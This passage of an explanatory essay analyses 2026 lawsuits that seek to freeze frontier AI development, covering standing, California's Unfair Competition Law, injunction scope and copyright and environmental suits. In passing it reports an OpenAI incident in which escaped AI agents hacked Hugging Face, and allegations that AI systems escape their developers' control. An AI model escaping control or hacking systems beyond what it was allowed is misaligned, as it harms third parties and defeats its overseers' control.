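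There is no comparable evidence about Stop AI's own effect on public opinion. The group cites a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence, but the poll dates from 2023, before the group existed. Ellen doubted that most of those people felt strongly about it and hoped that protests would make them care more. Reichstadter says that the blockades attracted attention around the world, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial began. Her jailing did make the news in Britain and India. Sanders and Casar announced their bill less than three weeks after she went to jail, but they cited failures of control at AI companies as their reasons, not the protests.

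## Lawsuits that ask courts to halt AI development

On 12 November 2026, three months after Kaufmyn went to jail, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to find that AI companies are breaking the law. Kaufmyn had asked the same court to excuse her for breaking the law. The nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building anything more capable than they already have.

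The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs request two orders. One would forbid the companies to develop or deploy systems more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

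Neither order would stop a company from using its existing models to automate mines and chip factories, and Casar's narrower ban wouldn't either. The judge would also need a way to measure capability. A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at programming than the old one, or a company might run ten thousand copies of the same model with better tools.

The companies had not responded in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to answer a complaint after they receive it. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

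### What the executives said

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though great companies would appear in the meantime. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) also describes a securities filing from two days before the suit, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite an AI catastrophe.

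Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. A Hawaii resident who quoted Altman's remark in an earlier campaign against OpenAI admitted that Altman was probably joking. The bad outcomes Amodei described need not include extinction. Companies write securities filings partly to protect themselves from investors' complaints that they weren't warned, so Anthropic's filing is better evidence that the company thinks a catastrophe is possible than that it thinks one is likely.

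Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's statements against that company, but Amodei does not speak for Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August that AI would benefit humanity as earlier technologies had. Amodei also qualified his warning in an interview quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, calling the chance of something bad "very low" if companies build AI in the right way. Anthropic could argue that it is doing so.

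### Uncontrolled or uncontrollable?

The complaint's central allegation, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, is that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". This claim concerns the methods available in 2026, not what is possible in principle. In a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Phil Aroneanu, who founded the Irreplaceable Education Fund, called for a freeze "until the technology is under control", which assumes that control may be achievable.

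The weaker claim is also easier to argue in court. California judges can exclude expert opinion that they consider speculative, and Landry and Ellen have no theorem that other mathematicians can check. The plaintiffs can instead cite recorded failures, such as the OpenAI incident in which the escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanders and Casar also cite this incident. After the incident, OpenAI wrote that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

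Hetzscholdt (2026) objects in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the plaintiffs equate incomplete understanding of AI with an inability to control it. Doctors, for example, prescribe medicines without being able to predict every effect. The distinction is sound, but the Hugging Face incident is evidence about control as well as understanding.

Earlier plaintiffs also asked for limits that could end:

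| Plaintiffs | Order requested | What would satisfy them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet users, 2023 | A freeze on OpenAI's products and their development | Independent review, stronger security and a compensation fund |
| A Hawaii resident, 2025 | No ChatGPT in Hawaii | Proof that OpenAI has adopted safety measures it called for |
| Florida, September 2026 | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Outside oversight |
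| Eight states, October 2026 | No self-improving OpenAI models | Assurance that the models share human values |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | No systems beyond the companies' current best, and no AI-led research into them | Aroneanu's condition is that the technology is under control |

The 2023 plaintiffs came closest to asking for a permanent limit. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they also wanted safeguards to stop the technology from "surpassing human intelligence and harming others". Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) invoked the same California law as the nonprofits, along with other laws, but did not lead to a freeze.

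A "permanent injunction" is an order that a judge makes after deciding the case, as opposed to a temporary one before trial. It need not last forever, because California judges can change or lift it if the facts or the law change. If a company later showed convincingly that it could control its AI, it could ask the court to let it resume development.

### Have the plaintiffs lost anything?

Before a judge considers whether AI is dangerous, the plaintiffs must show *standing*, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to. Fear of extinction alone does not give them standing under this law.

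The nonprofits answer that AI's dangers have forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This may be enough to let them sue. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent about 200 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, so the nonprofits will need records of other work they did in response to AI's dangers.

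State governments can sue more easily. The California Attorney General can enforce the same law without having lost money. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has already asked a court to restrict OpenAI's development, in the case listed above.

### Which law are the companies breaking?

The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which usually means practices that violate another law. Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofits list five such practices: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

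The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis, because breaking into computers is already illegal. California has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused harm autonomously. But a judge who found OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face break-in could order it to secure its testing environments, a much narrower order than one to stop all work on better models.

No American law forbids a company from building AGI, since Congress has not passed Sanders and Casar's bill. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al.*, California's Attorney General sued people for distributing computer code for 3D-printed guns, citing the Unfair Competition Law and two sections of the civil code that deal specifically with such guns. The nonprofits cannot cite an equally specific law against training a more capable model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest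 developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them keep building.

The plaintiffs also describe the companies' conduct as a *public nuisance*, a harm to the health or property of a whole community. A private person can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only if it harms them differently from the rest of the public, and extinction would harm everyone alike. The nonprofits may avoid that rule by presenting the nuisance as an unlawful business practice.

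Plaintiffs could also win by showing that the practices are "unfair". One test that California courts have used weighs a practice's harm against its benefits. Here, a judge would have to compare the risk of extinction with the lives that AI might save, a question on which Bostrom and Häggström disagree. California judges can decline to decide such cases if a ruling would require them to set complex economic policy. OpenAI made a related argument in the Hawaii case described in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, claiming that AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president.

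### Stopping a harm that has not happened

Courts can act before a disaster. California's law covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and the companies propose to build more capable models. But it is difficult to show that building them will probably hurt someone.

In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give the remaining plaintiff standing. The nonprofits are in a stronger position because their case is in a state court, which does not have to apply the federal rules on standing. They can also cite warnings from the people building the technology, whereas the physicists at the collider insisted that it was safe.

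However large the threatened harm, a judge would still need evidence that its claimed probability is right. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh any company's lost profits. But if judges accepted that reasoning whenever a plaintiff could describe a route to extinction, the collider would have had to close too.

Plaintiffs who want an order before trial usually have to show that they would suffer serious harm while they waited. A cyberattack next month might justify such an order, but the danger Landry describes, which might take 500 years, hardly would.

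### How far would an order reach?

A California judge has power over companies based in California and can punish them for disobeying an order, even if they disobey it in another state. But the Unfair Competition Law may not apply to everything they do elsewhere. In 2011 California's Supreme Court refused to apply it to overtime that Oracle employees living in other states had worked outside California, although Oracle was based in California. The AI companies could argue that the law also doesn't cover training a model in a Texas data centre. The nonprofits could answer that executives in San Francisco decide to train it and that the resulting harm would reach California.

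New York had a similar dispute over Prevagen, a supplement sold as an aid to memory. Mondaq's *Cognitive Dissonance* reports that a federal court barred its makers from making eight advertising claims anywhere in the country, after a trial in a case that New York's attorney general brought under state law. The makers appealed the order's scope. Barring advertising claims nationwide is also much less drastic than barring research.

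Even a worldwide order against these five developers would not stop others, such as Microsoft and Alibaba, that are not defendants. A California judge also has little power over a Chinese company's laboratories. The order might delay dangerous AI, but it could not replace a treaty.

### When extinction is beside the point

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, a federal case tried in Oakland in 2026, Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making company. His lawyers wanted Stuart Russell, who would testify at Kaufmyn's trial that summer, to explain the risk that AI might kill everyone, but the judge refused to let the jury hear about extinction.

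Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 30 April to allow testimony about AI extinction scenarios. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her explanation: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Whether OpenAI broke its charitable promises does not depend on how dangerous AI is, so the testimony would not have helped the jury decide. She acknowledged that there were risks and said a federal court might one day hold a trial about them.

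Her decision therefore does not count against the nonprofits' case, which is about those risks. If the case reaches trial, their experts would also testify before a judge instead of a jury, because judges decide claims under California's Unfair Competition Law.

### Sued for speed and for slowing down

The companies also face legal pressure to keep developing AI. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading developers slow down together, and his main rivals agreed the same day. Subscribers to their chatbots then sued, arguing that competitors are not allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" and that a slowdown would make subscriptions worth less.

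A company that wanted to slow down might therefore find a court order useful. It could stop without making an agreement with its competitors, and it would know that the other defendants had to stop too.

Lawsuits may also influence companies before any ruling. After Florida asked for outside oversight in September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. This does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause, since the companies also agreed to slow down that month.

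### Ellen's indirect route

Ellen has long favoured lawsuits that do not require anyone to prove that AI is uncontrollable. In a funding proposal, *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, he describes bringing together groups that AI companies have already harmed and looking for cases against "AI data piracy, misuses, and compute". The groups include environmentalists concerned about toxic emissions from computing hardware. He argues that court injunctions are a tested way to restrain companies and do not require new laws or international cooperation.

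This fits Remmelt Ellen's broader plan to restrict AI companies' data, labour, uses and hardware. *Remmelt's Quick takes* (2024) lists causes to fund, including Stop AI, the legal nonprofit Foxglove, and two groups lobbying in Europe against the mass copying of artists' work. In March 2025 he shared a map of 40 American copyright suits against AI companies.

When a company copies a novelist's book, the novelist has an obvious injury and a specific law to cite, so these cases avoid most of the nonprofits' difficulties. But the remedy usually matches the injury, which is a problem for anyone trying to halt AI development. In a case against Anthropic, a judge ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that keeping millions of pirated copies was not. The case was settled, and Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'* reports that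 authors could expect about $3,000 per work.

The settlement covered roughly half a million works, so it cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion, just over 2% of the $64 billion that the company planned to raise by selling shares in November 2026. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, it would have cost $75 billion, more than the share sale would raise. Copyright suits could therefore threaten a company's survival, but a company can avoid them by buying books or licences. Once it has paid, the authors may have no further complaint, even though the AI is no safer.

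Labour suits could even work against Ellen's aim. Better pay for the people who label data and moderate content would be fair to them, but it would also give companies another reason to automate their jobs. The decoupling of machines from people that Landry describes happens through many such cost-saving decisions.

Environmental cases are more relevant to the danger that Ellen describes, because they concern the mines, power stations and factories that self-sufficient AI would need. A court can stop construction at a particular site, and a delay of several years would slow the growth of this infrastructure, regardless of the judge's views on extinction. But a company that cleaned up its emissions could usually start building again. A solar-powered chip factory that ran without people might satisfy every environmental regulator and still be what Ellen wants to prevent.
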